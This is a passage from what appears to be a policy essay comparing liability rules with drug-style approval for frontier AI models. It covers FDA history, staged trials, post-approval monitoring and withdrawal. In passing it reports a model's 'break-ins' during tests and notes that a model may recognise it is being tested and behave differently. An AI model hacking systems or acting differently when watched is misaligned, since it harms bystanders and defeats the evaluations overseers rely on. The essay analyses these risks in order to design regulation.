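For a catastrophe, the last two considerations strongly support regulation. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected payment is only $1 billion. A $2 billion precaution that removed the whole risk would be worth it for society but not for the company. Compulsory insurance would help only if an insurer could cover the full $1 trillion.

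Developers could also escape many lawsuits because victims may not notice the harm, as with Claude's break-ins during tests. And if someone builds a weapon with advice from several models, there may be no evidence of which one gave the crucial help.

Even Shavell's first consideration, that developers know more about the risks than regulators do, supports liability less than it seems to, because developers don't know some of the risks themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree about the dangers. When they disagree, and harm is hard to trace or too large to pay for, testing and approval work better. A government could require approval for the dangers that could bankrupt a developer and rely on liability for the rest.

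### What a drug has that a model lacks

Drug approval combines several of these rules, and many proposals for AI copy it. After the 1937 poisonings, Congress required makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The drug could go on sale unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave the agency 180 days and required both proof that a drug worked and the agency's explicit approval.

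If an agency has too few staff to read every application, it matters what happens to the unread ones. Approving them by default may allow the release of models that fall below the standard. Refusing them by default may block models that meet it, and also gives companies a strong reason to send clear evidence and to lobby for a better-funded agency.

Drug trials use a version of two-stage approval with more stages, each exposing more people only after the previous one has gone well enough. The first trial typically has 20 to 100 people, the second up to several hundred, and the third between about 300 and 3,000. The drug's maker pays for the trials and has to show that the drug is safe and effective.

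Even if none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, so the FDA continues to collect reports after approval. It approved Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. Three months later the makers withdrew it because a few patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection, at a rate of about one in 1,000. The drug returned in 2006 with a strict programme for registering and monitoring patients. Fable's withdrawal and return followed a similar course in less than three weeks, though nobody had reported injuries.

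A frontier model can have some of these features, depending on how the developer releases it.

| Feature of drug approval | Model that runs on the developer's computers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in stages | Possible, as with Mythos Preview | Possible only before publication |
| Burden of proof on the maker | Possible, if the law requires it | Possible, if the law requires it |
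| Fixed product | Weights can stay the same, but filters and tools change | Anyone can alter it |
| Monitoring after approval | The developer can keep records of use | Nobody sees most of the use |
| Withdrawal | Quick | Impossible once others have copies |

The law can put the burden of proof on an AI developer as easily as on a drug company, but giving the developer a way to meet that burden is much harder. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer agree during training on a list of requirements and an experiment for each, and that the developer run the experiments before release. But it describes both the list and the experiments as unsolved problems.

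A drug trial provides evidence about the pill a patient takes years later because the drug stays the same. Regulators could freeze a model too, but as discussed earlier, freezing it can itself cause harm.

Drug trials have other advantages that no AI law could provide. A drug can't recognise that it is in a trial and act differently, as a model might. Next year's patients will have much the same bodies as this year's volunteers, but people keep finding new uses for a model. Volunteers also agree to take part and bear most of the risk themselves, whereas most of the people a model might harm through hacking are outside the trial and haven't agreed to the risk.

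Withdrawing a drug is also easier than withdrawing published model weights. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find a poisonous medicine, and they recovered every remaining gallon. Inspectors searching for copies of a model file could never be sure they had found them all.

Drug trials usually take years, but a successful drug may stay on sale for decades. A one-year trial of Mythos Preview would have ended long after Mythos 5 replaced it. Regulators can reuse evidence from an original drug when they review a generic, because the two have the same active ingredient and laboratories can measure whether it reaches the blood at the same rate. Reusing evidence from one AI model for the next could also save time, but nobody has a comparable measurement to show that a new Claude model is as safe as the last one.
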